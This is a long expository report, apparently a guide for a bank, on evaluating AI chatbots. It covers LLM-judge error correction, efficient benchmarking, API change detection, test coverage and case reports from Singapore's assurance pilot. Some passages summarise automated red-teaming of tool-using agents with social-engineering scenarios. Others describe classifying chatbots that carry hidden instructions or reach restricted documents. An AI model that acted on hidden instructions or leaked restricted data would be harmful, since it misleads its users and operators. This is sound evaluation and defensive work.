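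On the hardest set, where earlier checkers had often disagreed, no standard method scored above 69 per cent. Tamber and colleagues raised this to 84 per cent by showing the judge human-annotated summaries of the same article. That judge caught 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones. All of these judges are fairly old, and newer ones may do better. The improved method requires people to annotate other answers based on the same source, which a bank would have to pay for.

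Even a perfect faithfulness metric measures only whether an answer agrees with the source document, not whether it is true. If the bank raised its overdraft fee from 10 to 15 euros and forgot to update one document, a chatbot that reads this document and answers "10 euros" is completely faithful but wrong. The correct answer, "15 euros", scores zero because it contradicts the document.

Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, found the same limitation in practice. He compared metrics from four libraries with human scores for answers to 96 business questions at a French telecoms company. The faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with the human scores, which he expected because they don't use the reference answer. Metrics from the RAGChecker library correlated very strongly. But Brabant tested only one system, and he points out that a metric that only measured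 how easy each question was would also correlate with the scores, but would be useless for comparing two systems.

### How often LLM judges are wrong

A judge that looks for failures can be described by its sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, the share of good answers it passes. A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of mistake the judge makes.

In *SARSteer* (2025), people and an LLM judge both labelled 500 outputs as safe or unsafe. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe outputs, a sensitivity of 98 per cent. It also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so its specificity was 86 per cent. In all 43 cases the model under test had refused a dangerous request and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative, so the judge seems to have reacted to the topic.

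Classifiers built for content moderation can make the opposite mistake and miss harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of harmful items and ShieldGemma 50.2 per cent. They raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, which wrongly flagged 33 per cent of harmless items on average. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) may contain the most worrying result for a bank. It found that language models were generally poor at detecting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at detecting explicit harm such as violence. A high score on a general safety test is therefore weak evidence that a judge will detect bad advice about a loan.

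Judges also favour certain answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists biases towards longer answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position and answers by the judge model itself. If two chatbots are equally accurate but one writes longer replies, the judge may consistently favour that one, and grading more answers will only make the false difference look more certain. For many numerical scores, the risk of a false finding in Arawjo's simulations was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect", probably because even a small bias stands out when the judge makes little random error.

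The human labels can also be wrong, or cover a narrower question than the judge does. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims in source material and labelled each answer by whether it repeated the planted claim. It then reviewed 25 answers that the judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted claim. None was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. A bank that measures its judge's accuracy should therefore have someone review the disagreements before counting them as the judge's errors.

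### Correcting the count

If a bank knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the failure rate. Some flags are real failures and the rest are false alarms, so

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12 per cent of the chatbot's answers. The corrected failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3 per cent.

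The same judge is much more misleading when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1 per cent, 1,000 answers contain 10 failures and 990 good answers. The judge flags eight of the failures and about 50 of the good answers, or 5.75 per cent of all answers. About 86 per cent of the flags are wrong. The judge's flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 20 per cent and too low when it is above.

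The correction only partly helps in such a case, because the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. With a flagged rate of 5.75 per cent, a specificity of 0.95 gives an estimate of 1 per cent, while 0.96 gives 2.3 per cent and 0.94 gives slightly less than zero. When failures are rare, it is better to have people read every flagged answer. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the judge missed.

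The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. The smaller *J* is, the more the formula magnifies errors. At *J* = 0.1, a chance error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured *J* for two judges that graded answers to difficult exam questions. *J* ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology, so a judge's quality in one subject is a poor guide to its quality in another.

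### What a small human sample adds

The bank can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people grade some answers that the judge has also graded. Those estimates have chance errors of their own. If *F* is the flagged rate among *n* judged answers, *T* is the corrected rate, and the human sample contains *b* failures and *g* good answers, the squared standard error of *T* is approximately

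[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *T*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*g* + *T*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*b*] / *J*²,

where *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers, but the other two depend only on the human labels.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the corrected accuracy in that example is zero, and the interval is narrower because it can't extend any lower. If the same judge had marked half the answers correct, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

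Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample differently, without calculating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose the judge flags 12 per cent of 1,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge flags 12.5 per cent, but people grade the same answers and find that 9.5 per cent are failures. The judge's rate was three percentage points too high on that sample, so the basic method subtracts three points from its rate for the 1,000 answers and gets 9 per cent.

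A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human figure and gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = human rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on the 1,000 − judge's rate on the 200).

Here *λ* is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With *λ* = 0.5 the estimate is 9.5 + 0.5 × (12 − 12.5), or 9.25 per cent. If the judge is useless, *λ* falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human grades.

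The table compares the methods for the example judge when the true failure rate is 9.3 per cent. The figures come from the formula above and, for the basic prediction-powered method, from the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 1,000 answers | 12% | ±2.0 |
| People only, 200 answers | 9.3% | ±4.0 |
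| Correction formula, both sets | 9.3% | ±5.2 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference, both sets | 9.3% | ±4.0 |
| PPI++, both sets | 9.3% | ±3.2 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest range, but its answer is wrong. The correction formula removes the bias, but the bank would get a more precise estimate by using only the 200 human grades. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to do better than human grades alone.

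PPI++ does better here, with 200 human grades giving the precision of about 320. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that the squared correlation between the judge's grades and people's should be at least 0.4 for this to be worthwhile, and that below 0.2 the judge is too poor to use. In the example it is about 0.45. His software requires at least 15 human labels, but even 15 is very few for a bank, since at a failure rate of 9 per cent they would contain one or two failures.

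All of these methods need a suitable sample of human-labelled answers. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers resemble the rest, so the bank has to pick them at random rather than look for interesting cases. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction formula still works when the sample contains an unusual share of failures, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the labelled answers as for the rest.

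That condition often fails when the bank compares two systems. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval missed the true value. A bank that compares two chatbots therefore needs human grades for both.

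The same applies to comparisons within one chatbot. If the judge is equally accurate on answers to original and misspelt questions, its false alarms cancel in the subtraction and the measured effect is *J* times the true one. At *J* = 0.75, typing errors that cause eight extra failures per 100 questions will appear to cause six. If the judge is less accurate on answers to the misspelt questions, the comparison can show an effect that doesn't exist.

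With a budget of 240 queries, the bank could have people grade 60 answers and leave 180 to the judge. PPI++ would then give a margin of about 6 points. If people graded all 240, the margin would be 3.7 points and there would be no judge errors to correct. At two minutes per answer, grading all 240 would take one employee eight hours.

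## Experiments on choosing fewer queries and measuring what they cover

Grading 240 answers by hand would take the bank eight hours, so it has reason to ask fewer questions even when the queries cost little. Reusing stored answers doesn't reduce the grading time. The bank would need a smaller set of questions that reveals nearly as much as the large one.

Most research on choosing fewer queries uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that many models have already answered. The past results show which questions are hard and which ones the same models get wrong, and software can use these patterns to choose questions for the next model.

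### Questions that stand in for others

One method, Anchor Points, estimates a model's score from a few representative questions. It groups questions that the same older models tended to get right or wrong. The new model then answers only the most central question in each group, and each answer is weighted by the size of its group. If three groups contain 500, 300 and 200 questions and the model correctly answers the questions from the first and third, its estimated score is 70 per cent. In practice, subsets have perhaps 10 to 50 questions.

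Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. It describes each question by its difficulty *b* and its discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model with ability *θ* answers correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Software fits *a* and *b* to the older models' results. For a new model, it only has to estimate *θ*, which it can use to predict the model's results on every question in the benchmark, including those the model wasn't given.

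Some questions are more useful than others for estimating *θ*, and a question's Fisher information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), measures how useful it is. A question with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 has an information of 1 for a model of ability 0, which has an even chance of getting it right. For a model of ability 3, which almost always gets it right, the information is about 0.01, so it would take roughly 100 such questions to learn as much. The standard error of *θ* is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

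An adaptive test uses this to pick the most informative question for the current estimate of *θ*, then updates the estimate and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of questions or a small enough standard error. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question, so every model tends to get questions it has a middling chance of answering correctly, and the raw share of wrong answers can't be read as a failure rate.

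*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) compares its adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, with several others, including tinyBenchmarks (Polo and colleagues, 2024), which combines item response theory with a fixed set of 100 questions. The comparison used six benchmarks and six language models at different stages of training. Hofmann and colleagues predicted each model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another that tests the same ability. The table shows how many places the predictions were off on average.

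| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, item response | tinyBenchmarks | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | | 8.3 |

(Plain accuracy oddly gets worse between 50 and 100 questions. The paper gives the same 20.0 and 15.2 for Anchor Points, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.)

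Fluid Benchmarking did about as well with 10 questions as random questions scored with item response theory did with 100. Its scores also fluctuated much less from one stage of training to the next. With 100 questions, a measure of this fluctuation was 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking, 19.8 for random questions and 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Fluid Benchmarking also avoided questions with wrong reference answers, because these tend to have low discrimination. On a general-knowledge test, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 such questions on average, against 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking's set.

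### Rankings and failure rates

A method can rank models well without measuring how often any of them fails. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. They wanted the ranking of ten new models on a few prompts to correlate above 0.90 with the ranking on the full benchmark. On the benchmarks where they achieved this, they needed at most a fifth of the prompts. AIR-Bench 2024 required about 0.1 per cent, or roughly six of 5,694.

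Six prompts can help a buyer choose the safest of ten models, but they can't show whether that model is safe enough. If all ten models became twice as dangerous, the ranking might not change. To build fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues also discard prompts on which nearly all models behave the same way. This doesn't harm a ranking, but a prompt that every model fails still adds to each model's failure rate, and a new model may be the first to fail a prompt that all the others handled safely.

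They also report that abilities separate models with nearly perfect safety scores. On one benchmark, models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 have abilities almost five units apart. But the raw scores already show that difference when read as failure rates, which are 43 and 1 per 1,000 prompts.

### New models unlike the old ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured errors in estimated benchmark scores. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Each method estimated a new model's score on the whole benchmark using that model's answers to no more than 50 questions.

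When the new and old models came from the same random mix, most methods beat the plain average of 50 random questions. A method from tinyBenchmarks reduced the average error by 30 per cent. A much simpler method reduced it by 37 per cent by picking 50 questions at random and converting the results into a score with a regression fitted to the older models' results. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the best raised the reduction only to 42 per cent, so selecting questions carefully seems to matter less than the regression. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a 37 per cent reduction makes 50 questions about as accurate as a plain average of 125. This saving is useful but modest compared with the reductions reported for rankings.

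When the new models were better than the old ones, the advantage largely disappeared, and none of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average. In one experiment, the regression learned only from image-recognition models with less than 80 per cent accuracy. It still worked for new models in that range, but its estimates became much worse for more accurate ones. The old results probably couldn't show which questions a strong model would still get wrong. Buyers mostly test new models, so they are likely to face this problem.

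Zhang and colleagues propose a method that corrects for it, closely related to the prediction-powered inference described earlier. For *n* tested questions out of *N*, the estimate is

score on the tested questions + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (predicted score on the rest − predicted score on the tested questions).

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of 50 questions right, and a prediction based on older models gives 90 per cent for those questions but 86 per cent for the other 950. The 50 questions were probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 90 − 0.95 × 4, or 86.2 per cent. This method beat the plain average even for models better than the older ones, but its advantage shrank as the gap in accuracy grew.

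*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, an anonymous submission, reports that fixed subsets built from earlier models do not generalize well and proposes a tailored subset for each new model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tries to identify unreliable score predictions, partly from how much different prediction methods disagree. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the question statistics regularly, since a question that no old model could answer gets the maximum difficulty.

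A more basic problem for the bank is that no other model has answered its questions. Having 100 models answer 1,000 questions would take 100,000 queries. If the resulting subset saved 950 queries per test, the bank would have to test more than 100 chatbots to save as many queries as it had used. These methods suit public benchmarks with published results much better than questions about one bank's own products.

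### Classifying a model from its answers

Old results can also help answer a yes-or-no question about a new model, such as whether it has access to documents it shouldn't see. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, use models for which the answer is already known to work out which group a new model belongs to.

Software sends the same *m* queries to every model and turns the answers into embedding vectors. For each query *q*, it computes a squared distance *d*²(*q*; *f*, *f*′) between the answers of models *f* and *f*′. The distance between the two models is the square root of the average of these squared distances over the queries. Multidimensional scaling then places each model as a point in a space with a few dimensions so that the distances between points match the measured ones. A classifier learns which parts of this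 space belong to which group and assigns the new model to a group.

The choice of queries strongly affects how well they separate models. Helm and colleagues made 100 versions of a small language model, half of them with questions about politics and government in their training data. Five queries about politics separated the two groups well. Five queries on topics that were in none of the models' training data separated them much less well, though still better than chance on average.

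The discriminative factorization describes this difference between queries mathematically. It splits each squared distance into *r* terms:

*d*²(*q*; *f*, *f*′) = *α*₁(*q*) *φ*₁(*f*, *f*′) + … + *αᵣ*(*q*) *φᵣ*(*f*, *f*′).

Each term stands for one way the models differ. The number *φ* measures how far apart two models are in that respect, and *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the query reveals the difference. In the example, a query about taxes might have a high *α*, while a query about gardening might have an *α* near zero.

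Let *ρ* be the probability that a randomly chosen query has an *α* of exactly zero for a given difference. Then *m* random queries all miss that difference with probability *ρᵐ*. Adding these probabilities for all *r* differences leads to the guarantee

probability that no classifier on the map beats chance ≤ *ρ*₁ᵐ + … + *ρᵣᵐ* + *γ*(*n*).

The last term depends on the number of labelled models, *n*, and approaches zero as *n* grows. The risk of complete failure therefore falls exponentially with the number of queries. To keep it below *δ*, with enough labelled models, it suffices to use

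*m* = ln(*δ*/2*r*) / ln *ρ*

queries, rounded up, where *ρ* is the largest of the individual values. For *δ* = 5 per cent, *ρ* = 0.7 and a single difference, that is 11 queries. Five differences take 15, and a single difference with *ρ* = 0.9 takes 36.

The guarantee is weaker than these small numbers suggest, because it only ensures that the classifier beats chance, which one that is right 51 per cent of the time also does. Under a stronger version, the error is close to the lowest possible for the task, provided that different answers never get the same embedding vector. Both versions apply to the best possible classifier on the map, which may be better than the one the software learns. The number of labelled models needed depends on the task.

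In simulations by Helm and colleagues, the results depended on the number of yes-or-no differences between models. With 100 labelled models and five differences, the risk of failure fell with more queries, as the theory predicts. With ten differences, it stayed near 50 per cent however many queries they used. Ten differences allow 1,024 types of model, and 100 labelled models are too few to learn from.

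To find good queries without knowing the topic, the software tabulates the squared distance between every pair of labelled models on every query. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that explain most of the table. The number of strong patterns estimates *r*, and a query's weight in them indicates how useful it is.

Helm and colleagues tested this on the politics example and two other tasks. In one, half of 100 chatbots had a hidden instruction to favour natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. In the other, 120 chatbots answered questions about a fictional company, and some had access to restricted finance or personnel documents. All three tasks had one dominant pattern. The software's division of queries into useful and useless ones matched the intended division only loosely, with agreement of 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.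 Even so, the queries it chose did at least as well as random ones in every task. In the restricted-documents task, with 80 labelled chatbots, ten chosen queries were enough to bring the classification error close to zero, while about 20 of the queries it classed as useless still gave an error above 10 per cent.

The method needs only ten queries to a new system, but building the labelled collection first takes 16,000 calls, because 200 candidate queries go to each of 80 chatbots. The chatbots in each task were variants of the same base model, so a supplier's product with a different base model might land far from all of them for unrelated reasons. The method suits a company that can build many versions of its own system and wants to check later ones. It can indicate that a chatbot has access to restricted documents, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot reveals them.

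*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses a similar map to predict benchmark scores, with budgets as small as one query per model and task. It too draws on responses from previously evaluated models.

### Noticing that a model has changed

Many companies use a model through an API, which lets their software send queries to a provider's computers. The provider may replace the model or compress it to save money without telling anyone. A customer who kept some of the model's earlier answers can check for such changes by comparing them with new ones.

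In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should resemble a new answer as much as it resembles another old one. The test statistic is the average similarity among old answers, plus the average among new answers, minus twice the average between old and new. Shuffling the answers between the two groups shows how large this statistic gets by chance, as in the perturbation analysis described earlier.

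With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and the false alarm rate here was 5 per cent. The alterations included compression and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark a text as machine-written. Power was much lower for the mildest compression. It also fell when Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, as a customer who receives only plain text must do:

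| Actual model, when the customer expects Llama 3.1 8B | Power |
|---|---|
| A model from another family | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model | 75% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model with 8-bit compression | 7% |

The last figure is barely above the false alarm rate. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial endpoints (each a model as one provider offers it) against Meta's published weights and found differences in 11. An audit cost less than a dollar, although each verdict combined ten repetitions of the test, so it may have used up to 2,500 answers per set of prompts.

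In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only 15 queries each time they check whether a model has changed. They look for prompts, called border inputs, for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. Rounding can then make the model output either token, even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, so the model outputs the same token every time.

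Each check sends each of five border inputs three times and uses only the first token of each answer. In the ideal case, an unchanged model is equally likely to pick either of the two tied tokens, so it has a 25 per cent chance of giving the same token all three times for one input. It does this for all five inputs less than once in 1,000 checks. A changed model that no longer has any of these ties repeats its token for all five inputs in every check.

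Results for real changes are less clear-cut. Chauvin and colleagues altered nine small models in many ways and measured detection by the AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. Their method reached 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. Gao and colleagues' test at temperature zero reached 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. After a single step of further training, the smallest change of that kind, Chauvin and colleagues' method still had an AUC of 0.87.

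A test with an AUC of 0.9 is not reliable enough to use as an hourly alarm. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 88 false alarms. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight, one of which matched a provider's public announcement that it had redirected customers to a different model.

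The 15 queries don't include preparation. Finding border inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests for most endpoints, and recording the model's normal behaviour takes another 250. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found no border inputs for about a fifth.

### Why a change is easier to detect than a risk is to measure

Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious errors in the bank's chatbot from 1 to 2 per cent. The bank needs about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing this by counting errors. It might detect the update in 15 queries if it used border inputs.

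The difference comes from the choice of prompts. A change detector can use the prompts whose outputs change most, even meaningless ones that no customer would send. Any difference in the output counts, so nobody has to decide which answers are wrong. To measure a risk, the bank has to use questions like those its customers ask. About 98 per cent of the answers will be correct both before and after the update, so most queries reveal very little.

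For the same reason, a change detector doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or a fault. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences. A detector can also miss faults outside the model, since border inputs for the underlying model won't reveal an outdated fee in the bank's document store. The bank can use an inexpensive detector to decide when to repeat its full tests, but it should also repeat them after changing its own documents or instructions.

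### What a set of tests covers

Coverage by category is the share of individual values, such as topics or languages, that at least one test reaches. Coverage by combination is the share of combinations of these values that at least one test reaches, and it depends on how many values each combination contains.

Suppose the bank describes questions by five attributes with three values each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 full combinations. There are ten ways to choose two attributes and nine pairs of values for each choice, or 90 pairs in total. The following 11 tests include all 90 pairs. Software testers call such a table a covering array.

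| Test | Topic | Language | Spelling | Length | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts | English | Correct | Short | Student |
| 2 | Accounts | German | Few errors | Medium | Retired |
| 3 | Mortgages | English | Few errors | Medium | Employed |
| 4 | Cards | Portuguese | Correct | Medium | Employed |
| 5 | Cards | German | Many errors | Short | Employed |
| 6 | Cards | German | Few errors | Long | Student |
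| 7 | Accounts | Portuguese | Many errors | Long | Employed |
| 8 | Cards | English | Many errors | Long | Retired |
| 9 | Mortgages | German | Correct | Long | Retired |
| 10 | Mortgages | Portuguese | Few errors | Short | Retired |
| 11 | Mortgages | Portuguese | Many errors | Medium | Student |

The same 11 tests cover all individual values, all pairs, 41 per cent of triples (110 of 270) and less than 5 per cent of full combinations. A vendor who advertises "100 per cent coverage" should therefore say what it is a percentage of.

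If the chatbot always fails on mortgage questions in Portuguese, tests 10 and 11 will reveal it. If it fails on half of them, there is a 25 per cent chance that both tests pass. If it fails only when such a question is also spelled correctly, the bank will miss the failure, because no test combines all three conditions.

The tests can't estimate a failure rate either, because they don't reflect how often customers ask about each topic. Four of the 11 tests concern mortgages, however rare those questions are. Two failures in 11 tests is 18 per cent, but if the chatbot fails only on questions about mortgages in Portuguese, and those make up one customer question in 500, it fails on 0.2 per cent of real questions.

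The bank can use part of its budget for each purpose. With its original six topics, four languages and five styles, 30 well-chosen tests cover every pair. That leaves 210 of its 240 queries for randomly chosen customer questions. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error grows only from about 3.8 to 4.1 percentage points. The bank has to report the two sets of results separately, because only the random questions represent what its customers ask.

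Coverage can also be measured in embedding space, without a list of attributes. One measure is the average similarity between test questions. Another is the share of real customer questions that have a test question nearby, which can reveal kinds of questions that nobody thought to test. Both depend on the embedding model, which may place a sentence close to its negation.

### Whether varied tests find more failures

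Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), who work for Enkrypt AI, a vendor in this field, checked how varied a large set of automatically written tests was in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*. They tested two agents that can use software tools, one that took restaurant bookings and one that gave advice on shares, and ran each on four language models. For each of seven areas of risk, such as privacy and misuse of tools, software wrote 120 conversations designed to make the agent misbehave.

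Kumar and colleagues checked the scenarios in each area in three ways. The average cosine similarity between scenarios was below 0.7. Each type of attack, such as social engineering, made up 15 to 25 per cent of the scenarios. Twenty per cent of the scenarios were simple, 60 per cent were moderately complex and 20 per cent were complex.

These checks are fairly weak evidence of variety. The software applied a similarity limit of 0.7 when it wrote the scenarios, so the similarity check mostly confirms that the limit worked. A set of scenarios can also average below 0.7 and still contain many near-copies. The description of the scenarios is also inconsistent, because every scenario is supposed to have three to five turns but the simple ones are labelled single-turn.

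The share-advice agent had a higher average risk score than the booking agent, 40.5 against 29.5 out of 100, and its worst area was privacy, at 65. Kumar and colleagues first tried each scenario on a cautious agent and replaced those that provoked no worrying response. This selects for successful attacks, so the scores are not failure rates for ordinary use. In one area, a model crashed during the tests and received a risk score of zero. The affected scenarios count towards the 120 but tested nothing, so coverage figures should include only tests that produced a gradable answer.

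Kumar and colleagues didn't run a less varied set for comparison, so their study can't show whether variety helped find more failures. The experiments on change detection offer some indirect evidence. Gao and colleagues tested 16 endpoints for the two smaller Llama models. Prompts to continue Wikipedia articles revealed differences in three of them, and adding programming tasks and general instructions raised the number to six. Part of that gain may come from the extra queries. Chauvin and colleagues kept the number of queries the same and found that five prompts sent ten times each worked better than one prompt sent 50 times.

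Variety can also waste queries. In Helm and colleagues' politics example, mixing relevant and irrelevant topics made the queries more varied than asking about politics alone, but led to less accurate classification of the models. A tester who already suspects a particular fault should therefore concentrate queries on it, while one who doesn't know where the faults are has more reason to spread them out.

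## Case reports from deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far used public benchmarks or small models that researchers had deliberately altered. Trials on deployed products can show whether a testing method works with a company's data and access rules, how much work it takes and what obstacles arise. They rarely show how many failures the tests missed. A tester could measure this by planting known faults, such as 20 wrong fees in a bank's documents, and counting how many the tests catch, or by comparing the results with later customer complaints. No such check appears in the public accounts of QuantPi's trial with Unique or of a much larger trial on a road-safety chatbot.

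Both trials were part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The ground rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required each application to be live or about to go live, and the tester to come from outside the organisation that built or used it.

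The companies involved wrote most of these accounts themselves. In the Sandbox, the pilot's successor, each pair of companies writes its own case report and the AI Verify Foundation publishes it. The pilot's reports seem to have been written the same way, since testers refer in them to "our" methods. The Foundation lists introductions to potential customers and a chance to showcase their capabilities among the reasons for testing firms to join. Neither company in a pair gains much by publishing a high failure rate, so their admissions of difficulty deserve more trust than their claims of success.

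### An investment assistant for bankers

Unique's assistant helps bank employees prepare investment recommendations for clients. It finds stocks that match a plain-language request, uses a language model to draw reasons for each stock from fact sheets, and drafts a follow-up email to the client.

QuantPi tested the assistant and its document search separately, using the 100 or so samples from Unique and the modified copies described earlier. The AI Verify Foundation does not report how many samples fell into each slice. If the questions came from five domains in equal numbers, each domain had about 20 originals, too few to estimate its failure rate reliably.

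The origin of the samples is also unclear. The account describes the data as "anonymised, but real" but elsewhere warns that the test dataset "is synthetically generated and could have quality problems". Perhaps the documents were real and software wrote some of the questions or reference answers.

The two companies identified many more risks than they tested. Their list includes recommending cryptocurrencies to a client who may not trade them, giving worse advice to underrepresented groups, revealing too much about a client, and advisers using the tool for their own profit. The pilot tested accuracy, grounding in the source documents, and search quality. A bank therefore cannot infer from QuantPi's tests that anyone checked whether the assistant offers clients forbidden products.

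### Measuring a document search

An assistant that receives the wrong passages will probably give a wrong answer, however good its language model is. QuantPi used three metrics for the search. A bank's question about overdrafts shows how they differ. The reference answer is "An overdraft costs 15 euros", and the search returns three passages in this order:

1. "A replacement card costs 15 euros."
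2. "The fee for an overdraft is 15 euros."
3. "Branches open at nine."

Lenient retrieval accuracy is 1 if a relevant passage appears anywhere in the list, as it does here, and 0 otherwise. The reciprocal rank, the basis of the mean reciprocal rank described earlier, is 1/2. Word overlap rate is the largest share of the reference answer's words found in any one passage. The first passage contains three of the five words and the second contains four, so the score is 0.8.

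After the tests, QuantPi concluded that word overlap suited this search best because it ignores word order. The search combined several methods, and the retrieved passages usually contained much more text than the reference answer. But word overlap can mislead. Without the second passage, the search would have found nothing about overdrafts and still scored 0.6. A passage reading "An overdraft no longer costs 15 euros" would score a perfect 1. Longer passages and longer lists are also more likely to contain the right words, so a buyer can compare two word overlap rates only if both searches return similar amounts of text.

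Choosing the metric after seeing the results can favour a convenient answer, a risk described earlier for perturbation tests. QuantPi's reasons are sensible, but it could have given them before the test.

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, an account of a trial with Singapore Airlines, uses two other common measures. Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and retrieval recall is the share of necessary documents that the search found. In the overdraft example, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. Low recall and low precision need different repairs, since low recall means that the answer lacks material and low precision means that the model has to ignore a lot of irrelevant text.

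### No scores, and no baseline

Neither company published a score from the trial. In its blog post, under the heading "The Results: How we successfully manage risks for Investment Insights Agent", Unique gives no figures and explains that a limited set of documents restricted what the results could show. Elsewhere, Unique writes that the tests showed where retrieval affects the correctness of answers and helped it adjust its search and prompts. This is plausible, since even in a small test one clear failure may be enough to expose a fault. Without scores from before and after the changes, though, outsiders can't tell whether the assistant improved.

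The participants reported low statistical significance because of the small sample, and concluded that results from so few cases don't generalise. They also found scores hard to interpret. For example, they thought they could tell whether a score of 0.4 was good or bad only by comparing it with the score from a similar use case.

Even without a comparable use case, human grades for a sample of the answers could calibrate the scale, as described earlier. The assistant could also serve as its own baseline. Unique and QuantPi planned to replace its language model with models from other suppliers, but left this outside the pilot. The questions and reference answers were already in place, so this paired comparison would have needed few extra queries.

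### A road-safety chatbot and 160,000 questions

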